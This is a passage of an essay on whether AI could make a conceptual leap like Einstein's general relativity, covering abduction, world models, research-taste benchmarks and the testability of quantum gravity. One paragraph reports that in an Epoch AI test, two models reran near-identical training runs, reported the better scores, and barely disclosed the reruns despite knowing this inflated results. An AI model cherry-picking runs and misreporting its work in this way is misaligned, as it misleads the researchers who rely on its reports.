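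That is a good objection to a program that keeps only its best idea. PySR avoids this problem on a small scale by keeping a varied population of formulas, including some that are poor at first. A search for theories could do the same, although it would need a way to tell which complicated ideas were worth keeping.

AI-Newton better illustrates the limits of compression. Discarding one of the two equal kinds of mass shortened its list of concepts, so compression did not require explaining why they were equal.

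### Whether abduction is a separate ability

The premise about deduction is correct as far as it goes, because nobody can deduce a new axiom from a theory that contradicts it. But people can sometimes deduce it from something else. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, which describes forces as the exchange of particles. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

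- Gravity acts over unlimited distances, so the particle that carries it should have no mass.
- Every particle has a fixed amount of spin. A force carried by a particle of spin 1, like the photon, makes like charges repel, but masses attract.
- A particle of spin 0 would make masses attract, but it would not bend starlight.
- A particle of spin 2 does both. To be consistent, it has to respond to every kind of energy, including the energy of gravity itself. Adding the corrections for this leads to Einstein's equations.

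Feynman's argument doesn't require anyone to imagine falling, and the equivalence of gravity and acceleration is a result instead of an assumption. However, Feynman already knew general relativity, and his argument uses quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915. The example shows that there is more than one way to reach general relativity, but not that an AI could have reached it from the physics of 1911.

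Abduction may be less mysterious than the word "jump" suggests. A survey by Moein Salimi and colleagues, which Balani and Panda cite, divides it into two stages, generating hypotheses and selecting one. Computers can do both when somebody has defined the possibilities. AI-Noether, for instance, recovered missing axioms by working backwards from a formula. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* (2026) reports that Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. But he denies that they can invent an explanation that nobody has put into words before.

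Einstein did not have to invent the mathematics for general relativity, since tensor calculus had been in print since 1901, but he did have to see that it applied to gravity. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four routes to new mathematics and leaves open whether all of them count as abduction. If abduction is a collection of different skills, models may acquire some of them long before others.

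One of these skills is giving up a familiar answer. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested 14 models on abstract problems that have a standard answer, then added conditions that ruled it out. Three commercial models gave the standard answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions, and found the correct alternative in 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models can abandon a default when someone states clearly why it fails. The test doesn't cover coming up with the conditions, which Einstein had to do himself.

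In ULTRADISCOVERY's invented worlds, most models often rejected the old theory but could not produce a replacement. This is the best experimental support for Zahavy's conclusion, although it does not show whether the cause is the lack of a body.

### Whether Einstein needed a body

Zahavy calls Einstein's thought experiment "manipulative abduction", the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming hypotheses by acting on a model, in this case a mental one. He quotes Einstein as saying that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. In Zahavy's account, Einstein imagined how acceleration feels, found that he could not distinguish it from the remembered feeling of weight, and concluded that the two were the same.

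However, the imagined experience adds no information to Newton's laws. They already imply that everything in the accelerating box seems to fall at the same rate, and a language model can easily work this out. Einstein's new step was to say that the box contains a real gravitational field, which is an interpretation rather than a sensation.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Brown described a way to reach this interpretation by comparing formulas. When a car goes round a bend, the passengers feel pushed outwards by centrifugal force. Physicists call this an inertial force because it appears only when someone measures motion from a turning or accelerating position.

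| Force | Formula | What decides how strongly a body feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric | kq₁q₂/r² | Its charge, which has nothing to do with its mass |
| Centrifugal | mv²/r | Its inertial mass |
| Gravity | Gm₁m₂/r² | Its gravitational mass, which always equals its inertial mass |

In this respect, gravity resembles the centrifugal force more than the electric force. The centrifugal force behaves this way because the object's own inertia causes it. If gravity is also an inertial force, the equality of gravitational and inertial mass is no longer a coincidence. But then a falling stone must be moving in a straight line while a person sitting in a chair is not, so our idea of a straight line must be wrong. That leads to curved spacetime. Brown was explaining a theory he already knew, which is much easier than inventing it, but nothing in the reasoning requires having a body.

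*Abduction Without a Body* (Farmer, 2026) makes a more general case against the premise that abduction requires a body. A diagram or a change of notation can reveal that two things from different fields are the same, an inference Farmer calls "identity abduction". Farmer argues that a system can use such diagrams without a body, even though people with bodies developed them. In one example, a model looked at a figure from a theory about gravitational waves, proposed that the mathematics matched a method astronomers use to map dark matter, and then verified the match. Farmer doesn't present this as evidence of general scientific creativity, but if it holds up, one example is enough to show that abduction doesn't always require a body.

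The history of quantum theory also weakens the premise. Balani and Panda point out that Planck did not imagine any physical sensation when he introduced energy units. They say he was responding to the ultraviolet catastrophe, which is doubtful because, according to Nauenberg, he seems not to have known about it. But their point still holds, because Planck took the idea of counting units from Boltzmann's mathematics.

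Balani and Panda think AI lacks something else. They argue that scientists give up a theory when its errors become too burdensome to tolerate, while a language model uses the same amount of energy whether its answer is right or wrong. The second claim is true, but it's hard to see why it matters. PySR also uses as much electricity to test a bad formula as a good one, yet it discards the bad ones. And if an agent calculates an orbit and finds that it disagrees with observation, that result becomes part of the text it reads next. Balani and Panda have not tested whether a system would form better hypotheses if its energy use rose with its errors.

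Language models may still need some contact with the world. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that an AI could get this contact in a purely digital environment. Agents that run experiments in simulated worlds already have a limited version of it.

### Zahavy's remedy

Zahavy does not think the jump is beyond all AI. He proposes combining language models with interactive world models, neural networks that generate an environment and let an agent act in it. Google's Veo generates videos, and in his view it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in the videos it learned from. Google's Genie also responds to an agent's actions. An agent in such a world could cut an elevator's cable and see what happens to the people inside, instead of waiting for a video of it.

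This could help an AI explore hypothetical situations that nobody has described. But a world model can only simulate what it has learned or what its designers have built in. Light crossing Einstein's accelerating box bends far too little to be visible on video, so a world model trained on ordinary scenes would probably draw the beam straight. The agent could then wrongly conclude from the simulation that light doesn't bend.

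Einstein's thought experiment worked because he assumed that a principle held exactly and derived consequences that nobody had seen. A world model may make it easier for an agent to think of a principle, but the agent can't use the model to determine whether to trust the principle more than the simulation.

### Trained to answer

Thomas Wolf attributes the problem to AI's training rather than its lack of a body. In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, he describes being an excellent student who was disappointed to find himself a mediocre researcher. He was good at predicting what his teachers wanted but found it very hard to question what he had learned. He thinks people are wrong to imagine Einstein as a better version of a top student, and that AI companies are making the same mistake with language models.

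According to Wolf, companies train models to be helpful and test them on difficult questions with known answers. This produces "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of the data centre full of geniuses that some AI leaders have promised. To do what Copernicus did, a model would have to reject almost everything in its training data about the Earth's place in the universe. Nolan (2025) reports that Wolf repeated the argument in an interview that June, saying that models give plausible answers but lack the creativity to ask original questions.

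Some of the essay is already out of date. Wolf wrote that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 did that, by applying number theory to a question about points in a plane. Experts had believed the conjecture was true. Brown suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that mathematicians may have missed the disproof for this reason, whereas a model will spend time on an attempt that looks hopeless.

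But Wolf had anticipated results like this. He expected AI to produce unusually elegant proofs soon, and said they would not count as the kind of breakthrough he meant. He made a similar point about move 37, a surprising move by DeepMind's AlphaGo program against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Wolf considered it a brilliant solution to a problem that the rules of Go already defined, and said that inventing a game as good as Go would be the equivalent of Einstein's achievement. The LongChang experiment supports his view, because most of the models failed to detect an altered law of physics when nobody told them to look for one.

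Zahavy claims that language models are structurally incapable of such a breakthrough, whereas Wolf's argument is only about what companies reward, which they could change. Changing it would be difficult because a grader can easily mark an answer to an exam question, but it may take decades to find out whether "What if everyone is wrong about this?" was a good question.

### The optimists' case

Hassabis thinks that intuition is knowledge people have gained from experience and can't put into words. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that intuition "is not magic" and that an AI could in principle model it. His evidence comes from DeepMind's own programs. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many to check, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only those. AlphaFold had a similar problem, since an average protein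 could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways.

Hassabis lists three things that make a problem suitable for current methods: a huge space of possibilities, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Inventing a theory of gravity meets only the first condition well. If theories are like Go moves, an AI could learn which ones are plausible and search among them, but physics has had only a handful of changes as large as general relativity to learn from, whereas AlphaFold had about 150,000 known protein structures. The objective is also unclear, because nobody has a way to score a half-finished theory.

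In one version of his test, Hassabis asks whether a model with a 1910 knowledge cutoff could come up with general relativity, and he says that for now the answer is "clearly no". He would not be surprised if human-level AI required a few more breakthroughs as important as the transformer. He also considers asking the right question the hardest part of science.

Brown has given the most specific forecast. In December 2024 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that inventing general relativity from the physics of 1900 might be the very last thing language models learn to do, "perhaps in 10 years". He agreed that the models seemed to interpolate, or fill gaps between things they have seen. But he thought they were interpolating between more and more abstract ideas, and that at a high enough level of abstraction even the step from Newton to Einstein might count as interpolation.

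This view is appealing but hard to test, because almost any discovery looks like a gap between known ideas once somebody has made it. Brown's evidence about ability is stronger. He has given successive models the final exam from his graduate course on general relativity at Stanford. By late 2024 they got nearly everything right, up from a weak student's score a year earlier and zero three years earlier. Models have since gone well beyond exams, as the 49 solved problems in TheoPhysEval show. But in late 2024 Brown had not seen a model do even a toy version of what Einstein did, and ULTRADISCOVERY suggests that this is still very difficult for them.

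By July 2026, Brown was describing how AI might invent such a theory. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that general relativity needed very few facts, mainly the principles of special relativity and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which leaves a limited number of ideas to try. Einstein had to choose one idea and follow it for years, but a company with enough language models could try every idea at once. It could tell one model to treat the equality of the masses as the essential clue and another to give up simultaneity.

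Whether this would work depends heavily on the number of branches. If reaching the theory takes eight decisions with five options each, there are about 390,000 combinations. GPT-6 Astra solved research problems for under three dollars each. At three dollars per combination, the whole search would cost about $1.2 million. With 20 options per decision, there are 25.6 billion combinations, and the search would cost about $77 billion. A serious attempt at a theory would also take much more work than one of the problems GPT-6 Astra solved.

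The models also have to generate the right options. Einstein was convinced for years that the Sun's gravity left space flat. If a model relied on the same assumption, a thousand copies of it would all miss theories in which the Sun's gravity curves space. Telling each copy to drop a different assumption might prevent this, but only for assumptions that someone has noticed.

Brown admits that general relativity is an extreme case. He thinks physicists were lucky that so few facts led to such a powerful theory, and notes that Einstein had much less success with this approach later in life. String theorists have tried something similar with quantum gravity, relying on mathematical consistency because the decisive experiments might need a particle collider the size of a galaxy. This can succeed only if very few consistent theories exist. But in the physics of solids and liquids, researchers often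 have to do an experiment to find out which theory is right.

Brown had raised a related difficulty on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. If a computer running thousands of lines of thought came up with special relativity, it would need a way to recognise that this idea was better than the rest. It could check that the mathematics was consistent, but detecting that moving clocks run slow would require an experiment outside the data centre.

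## Who would choose the question, and how would a new theory be tested?

As Brown suggests, a company could have thousands of language models try every idea for a theory of gravity. But someone would first have to decide that gravity was the right problem, and the resulting theories would then have to be tested to find out which was true. At present, people do both. Models are improving quickly at choosing experiments, but they don't yet seem to be good at choosing questions. For quantum gravity, testing may be the harder problem, because better models alone would not supply the missing measurements.

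### Why new ideas are not the scarce part

Shalyt and colleagues think the most important skill AI lacks is posing the right question or inventing the right principle. A large enough search will turn up plenty of new ideas, so they don't blame a lack of creativity. The hard part is estimating in advance what they call an idea's "payoff-per-effort", which depends on how much work the idea will take, whether the result will be useful, and whether it will lead to a test that could refute it. A few leading physicists judge this very well but rarely write down how, so language models have little to learn from.

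Leading physicists can also be wrong. Planck reportedly advised Einstein not to work on gravity, because he would not succeed and nobody would believe him if he did. This was good advice by ordinary standards, since repairing Newton's theory would have taken much less time and would probably have worked. A model that copied the judgement of the best physicists of the time might therefore have avoided general relativity.

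An Asimov Press essay describes the same danger in systems that generate research ideas and then grade them. These systems usually give higher grades to ideas that agree with existing science or do well in simulated peer review, and a new framework would probably do neither. The essay also cites a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish more but collectively study a range of topics about 5% narrower. AI seems to draw them towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

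### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments once somebody has set the problem. Their eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data for a language model. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes and runs the code, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. It can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

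If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. GPT-4, from 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the experts.

These tasks were unusually convenient because the model could quickly get a reliable score for anything it tried. Einstein had no score at all while he was working on gravity. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

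Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model check 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Most followed a known recipe or combined known parts, and some changed a part, but none contained an entirely new part. Neither did the experts' submissions, so this result may reflect the tasks more than the models. The experts and models differed more clearly in how they accounted for luck. The best experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

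### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, run by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

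GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. The best of 20 runs of a useless method will usually score almost two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores, but their reports hardly mentioned the reruns.

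The human paper was probably in the training data of the newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still could not match its result. So the older models may have failed partly because the method is hard to carry out, not only because they lacked the idea. These results concern a single invention, and Owen and Bye describe them as early.

An experiment by Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton University gave a similar result. 张 reports that the team gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers about AI, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused. The researchers who wrote the two papers gave its work two points out of six and one out of six.

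All three tests concern AI research, where an experiment can produce a number in a few hours. A physicist may have to work on a problem for years before knowing whether it was a good choice. So Opus 5.5's success in TasteVal and the failures in the other two tests are weak evidence about whether it could have chosen to work on gravity in 1907.

### Choosing the question

In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

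*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that people later published. The models matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as human researchers did. This test would be a poor way to find an idea like Einstein's, which matched almost nobody else's. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to proposals that resembled no human paper. This suggests that the unusual proposals were mostly weak, although the experts might have underrated a revolutionary one.

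This kind of judgement is hard to test because experts don't fully agree on which proposals are good. To build a test for AI safety research, Anthropic collected experts' preferences on 92 pairs of proposals and looked for cases where people agreed. Even so, it estimates that another researcher would agree with the experts' choices only 77% of the time.

Some physicists who use the models also find them weak at choosing questions. Tilloy (2026), in *The short age of dragon riders*, writes that since about August the best public models have been stronger than most theoretical physicists, himself included, at most technical tasks. But he thinks they "still lack research taste" and are worse than the best researchers at finding good questions and at coming up with ideas that get them out of dead ends. Estadão reports that other researchers also say the models lack the taste to choose worthwhile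 questions.

Tilloy doesn't expect this to last, because models can now improve by solving new tasks and no longer depend on examples from people. That is a good reason to expect better calculations and proofs, but a weaker one to expect better questions, which are much harder to grade than answers. Some of the skill might still carry over, since the models in TasteVal became much better at choosing experiments, possibly without specific training.

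### What makes one theory better than another

If an AI did choose a good question and produced a theory, physicists would first check that it agrees with established theories wherever experiments have confirmed them. For example, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by an amount that depends on GM/rc², which is about one part in a hundred million at the Earth's distance from the Sun. This is why Newton's theory had worked so well.

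A quantum theory of gravity must likewise reproduce general relativity, and it can easily fail to. Oppenheim explains why in his criticism of Chandrasekaran's paper, which uses a method called canonical quantisation. A physicist starts with general relativity and replaces its ordinary quantities with quantum ones. The order of multiplication matters for quantum quantities, as it did for Heisenberg's arrays, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories. None of them is certain to reduce to general relativity at large scales.

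Physicists also prefer a theory with few adjustable numbers, since a theory with many can fit almost anything. The Standard Model has about 19 that physicists have to measure, including the strengths of the forces and the masses of many particles. They value scope as well. Maxwell replaced separate laws about electricity and magnetism with one set of equations, which also implied that radio waves exist.

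A successful new prediction is the most persuasive evidence for a new theory. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Farmer, 2026) distinguishes explaining a known result, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit, from predicting an unknown one, as he did with the bending of starlight. Light that just grazes the Sun should bend by an angle of 4GM/c²R, where M is the Sun's mass and R its radius. GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres and R is 696,000 kilometres, so the angle is 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory gives half that angle. The eclipse observations of 1919 favoured Einstein's figure, and later measurements have confirmed it far more precisely.

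The table compares general relativity with the two best-known approaches to quantum gravity. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and loop quantum gravity describes space as a network of very small discrete pieces.

| Criterion | General relativity in 1919 | String theory | Loop quantum gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with established theories | Gives Newton's law where gravity is weak | Gives Einstein's equations, but nobody has derived exactly the Standard Model | Physicists have not shown that it gives general relativity |
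| Adjustable numbers | G, which physicists had already measured, and a cosmological constant too small to matter here | None of the usual kind, but perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions to choose from | At least one |
| Scope | Gravity, space and time | All forces and particles | Gravity, space and time |
| Confirmed new predictions | The bending of starlight | None | None |

A theory can be simple and fit everything known, and still be wrong. Asimov Press gives the example of J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, like plums in a pudding. The model was simple and agreed with what physicists knew at the time, but experiments soon showed that an atom's positive charge is concentrated in a tiny nucleus.

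### The energy that physicists can't reach

Experiments have not settled which theory of quantum gravity is right because its effects should become large only at enormous energies. A rough calculation gives the energy:

- To reveal details of size L, a particle needs a wavelength of about L. Its energy must be about ħc/L, where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. A particle of energy E can therefore reveal details down to a size of about ħc/E.
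- Energy also produces gravity. If someone packs an energy E into a region smaller than about GE/c⁴, it forms a black hole.
- The two sizes are equal when E = √(ħc⁵/G), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV (billion electronvolts).

This is the Planck energy, about as much energy as a full tank of petrol, concentrated in one particle. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful collider in the world, reaches about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, which is too low by a factor of about 900 trillion. Its ring is 27 kilometres around. With magnets of the same strength, a ring that could reach the Planck energy would be about 2,500 light years around.

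Physicists could instead look for tiny effects at lower energies. In many theories, the size of these effects is roughly the square of the ratio of the experiment's energy to the Planck energy. For the Large Hadron Collider, this is about 10⁻³⁰, and no collider measurement is anywhere near that precise.

### A million consistent theories

If a thousand theories of quantum gravity all agree with general relativity and the Standard Model to within one part in 10³⁰, physicists can't tell them apart with today's collider experiments. An AI that added another thousand would not bring physicists closer to knowing which was right. It could still help by proving that some of the candidates are inconsistent, or by finding a measurable effect that everyone had missed.

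Physicists already have more papers to read. 张 reports that physicists submitted about 30% more papers on theoretical high-energy physics in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, and that growth had never exceeded 8% in the previous twenty years.

A theory could also win support without a new experiment by explaining numbers that physicists have measured but can't derive. For example, a muon is 206.77 times as heavy as an electron, and the Standard Model doesn't explain why. A theory that derived this ratio with no adjustable parameters would attract a lot of attention, much as general relativity did when it explained the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

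But this evidence becomes weaker if an AI can generate theories in bulk. Suppose it produced a million theories, and each had a one in a hundred chance of coming within 1% of the right ratio by luck. About 10,000 wrong theories would pass. If each theory also had to give five other unrelated numbers to the same accuracy, a wrong one would have a one in a trillion chance of passing, so probably none of the million would. The more theories an AI tries, the more numbers a theory has to match before physicists should believe it.

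### Tests that are within reach

Some experiments could reveal something about quantum gravity without reaching the Planck energy. One method is to let a small effect build up over a long distance. In some proposed theories, light slows down slightly as its energy increases. In 2009, NASA's Fermi telescope detected a 31 GeV photon from an exploding star or stellar collision 7.3 billion light years away. Its energy was 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the Planck energy, and if its speed had fallen by about that fraction, it would have arrived roughly a second late. It arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the burst began, which counts against a slowdown of that size. Later bursts have given stronger limits.

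Another experiment would test whether gravity is quantum. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed putting two tiny objects side by side, each in a superposition of two positions, a quantum state in which an object has no single definite position. If gravity is quantum, the pull between the objects should entangle them, so that measurements of the two are correlated in a way that classical physics can't explain.

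The effect depends on Gm²t/ħd, where m is the mass of each object, t is the time and d is the distance between them. For objects of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms that are 0.2 millimetres apart for 2.5 seconds, this is about 0.8, which should be large enough to measure. But these objects would be millions of times heavier than anything physicists have put in such a superposition, and the experimenters would have to keep out every other force that could entangle the objects.

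If the objects became entangled, this would be strong evidence against theories in which gravity is purely classical. It would not distinguish string theory from loop quantum gravity, because quantum theories of gravity should predict much the same result at such low energies. So the tests physicists can plan now could eliminate some theories, but probably could not identify the right one.

Not every new theory would have this problem. A theory of dark matter, for example, might make predictions that existing telescopes could check. Shalyt and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that the era of simple, testable revolutions in physics is over. They suggest using AI to investigate. If AI could find simple theories in invented worlds and rediscover relativity from old texts, but produced nothing comparable in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complicated or impossible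 to test.

### Systems designed to look for theories

To build an AI that looks for new frameworks, Shalyt and colleagues suggest training models to propose questions as well as answers, and to keep working on an unpopular idea for a long time instead of returning to the consensus. They also suggest a "theory-building sandbox", in which a model proposes a theory and algebra software checks whether the theory respects the required symmetries and is free of contradictions.

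Parts of such a system exist. Physicists have software that calculates what a theory of high-energy particles implies at low energies. Shalyt and colleagues want AI to do the reverse, starting from the known low-energy theory and searching for high-energy theories that would produce it. They cite a first attempt to do this for gravity, by Lifshitz and Kaminer, which was still unpublished as of July 2026.

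The history of the weak nuclear force shows why such a search might return too many answers. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described radioactive decay with an equation in which four particles meet at a point. Physicists later explained this as the exchange of a heavy particle, the W boson. The strength of Fermi's interaction is proportional to (g/M)², where g is the strength of the new force and M is the mass of the W, so measuring it fixes only the ratio M/g, at 123 GeV. A g of 0.65 with an M of 80 GeV fits, but so does a g of 1.3 with an M of 160 GeV. Physicists needed other experiments to show that the mass was about 80 GeV, and they found the particle at CERN in 1983.

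A more ambitious proposal is what Shalyt and colleagues call a "Reverse ITP". An ITP, or interactive theorem prover, is a program such as Lean. Lean keeps the axioms fixed, but the reverse version would change them:

- A model proposes temporary axioms, such as a symmetry.
- Software derives consequences that an experiment could refute.
- The system compares these with data and checks them for contradictions.
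- If something is wrong, it changes the axioms and tries again.

AI-Hilbert and AI-Noether already do small parts of this with polynomial equations, but nobody has built the full system. A contradiction shows that at least one axiom is wrong, but often not which one. In 1907, for example, a system could have removed the conflict between gravity and special relativity just by modifying Newton's law.

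They also suggest training one network on many kinds of physical measurement at once. A network that had to predict both the orbits of planets and the bending of starlight might be pushed towards general relativity, which explains both. But Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on orbits, and it predicted them very well without learning Newton's law, so a larger network might just learn more special cases.

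A program's discoveries can also mislead if its designer unknowingly built them in. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, which combined simple mathematical ideas and kept the ones that seemed interesting. According to Asimov Press, it reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which concerns sums of primes. But many of its concepts were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program. Anyone who builds a sandbox for physics will have to check for the same problem.

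### Laboratories that AI can run

AI can already carry out some real experiments. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that their robot, Adam, had proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes and tested its hypotheses by growing different strains. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool did 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture that used light to produce hydrogen from water about six times as well as the one it started with.

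Results from such laboratories still need careful checking. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined its data and argued that it had made no new materials. They attributed the mistake partly to errors in the software's analysis of the X-ray measurements.

In each of these cases, people chose the goal and built the instruments. Asimov Press notes that most automated laboratories work within a single field. They are good for searching through many similar experiments, but a new theory may need a measurement nobody has thought to make.

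The essay's example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century. Deaths were highest in low-lying districts. Farr took this as evidence that bad air was collecting there, but these districts were closer to the polluted Thames. An AI with his records could have predicted which areas would suffer most in the next outbreak, but the records contained nothing about microbes in the water. A laboratory that tested more air samples would not have found the microbes either.

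An automated laboratory would have been useful to Planck, because experimenters can measure black-body radiation repeatedly at different temperatures and wavelengths. It would have helped Einstein much less, because astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse to check whether starlight bends near the Sun, and one happens somewhere on Earth only about every eighteen months. A robot could help prepare the quantum gravity experiment with the two tiny objects, but physicists still have to work out how to do it even once.
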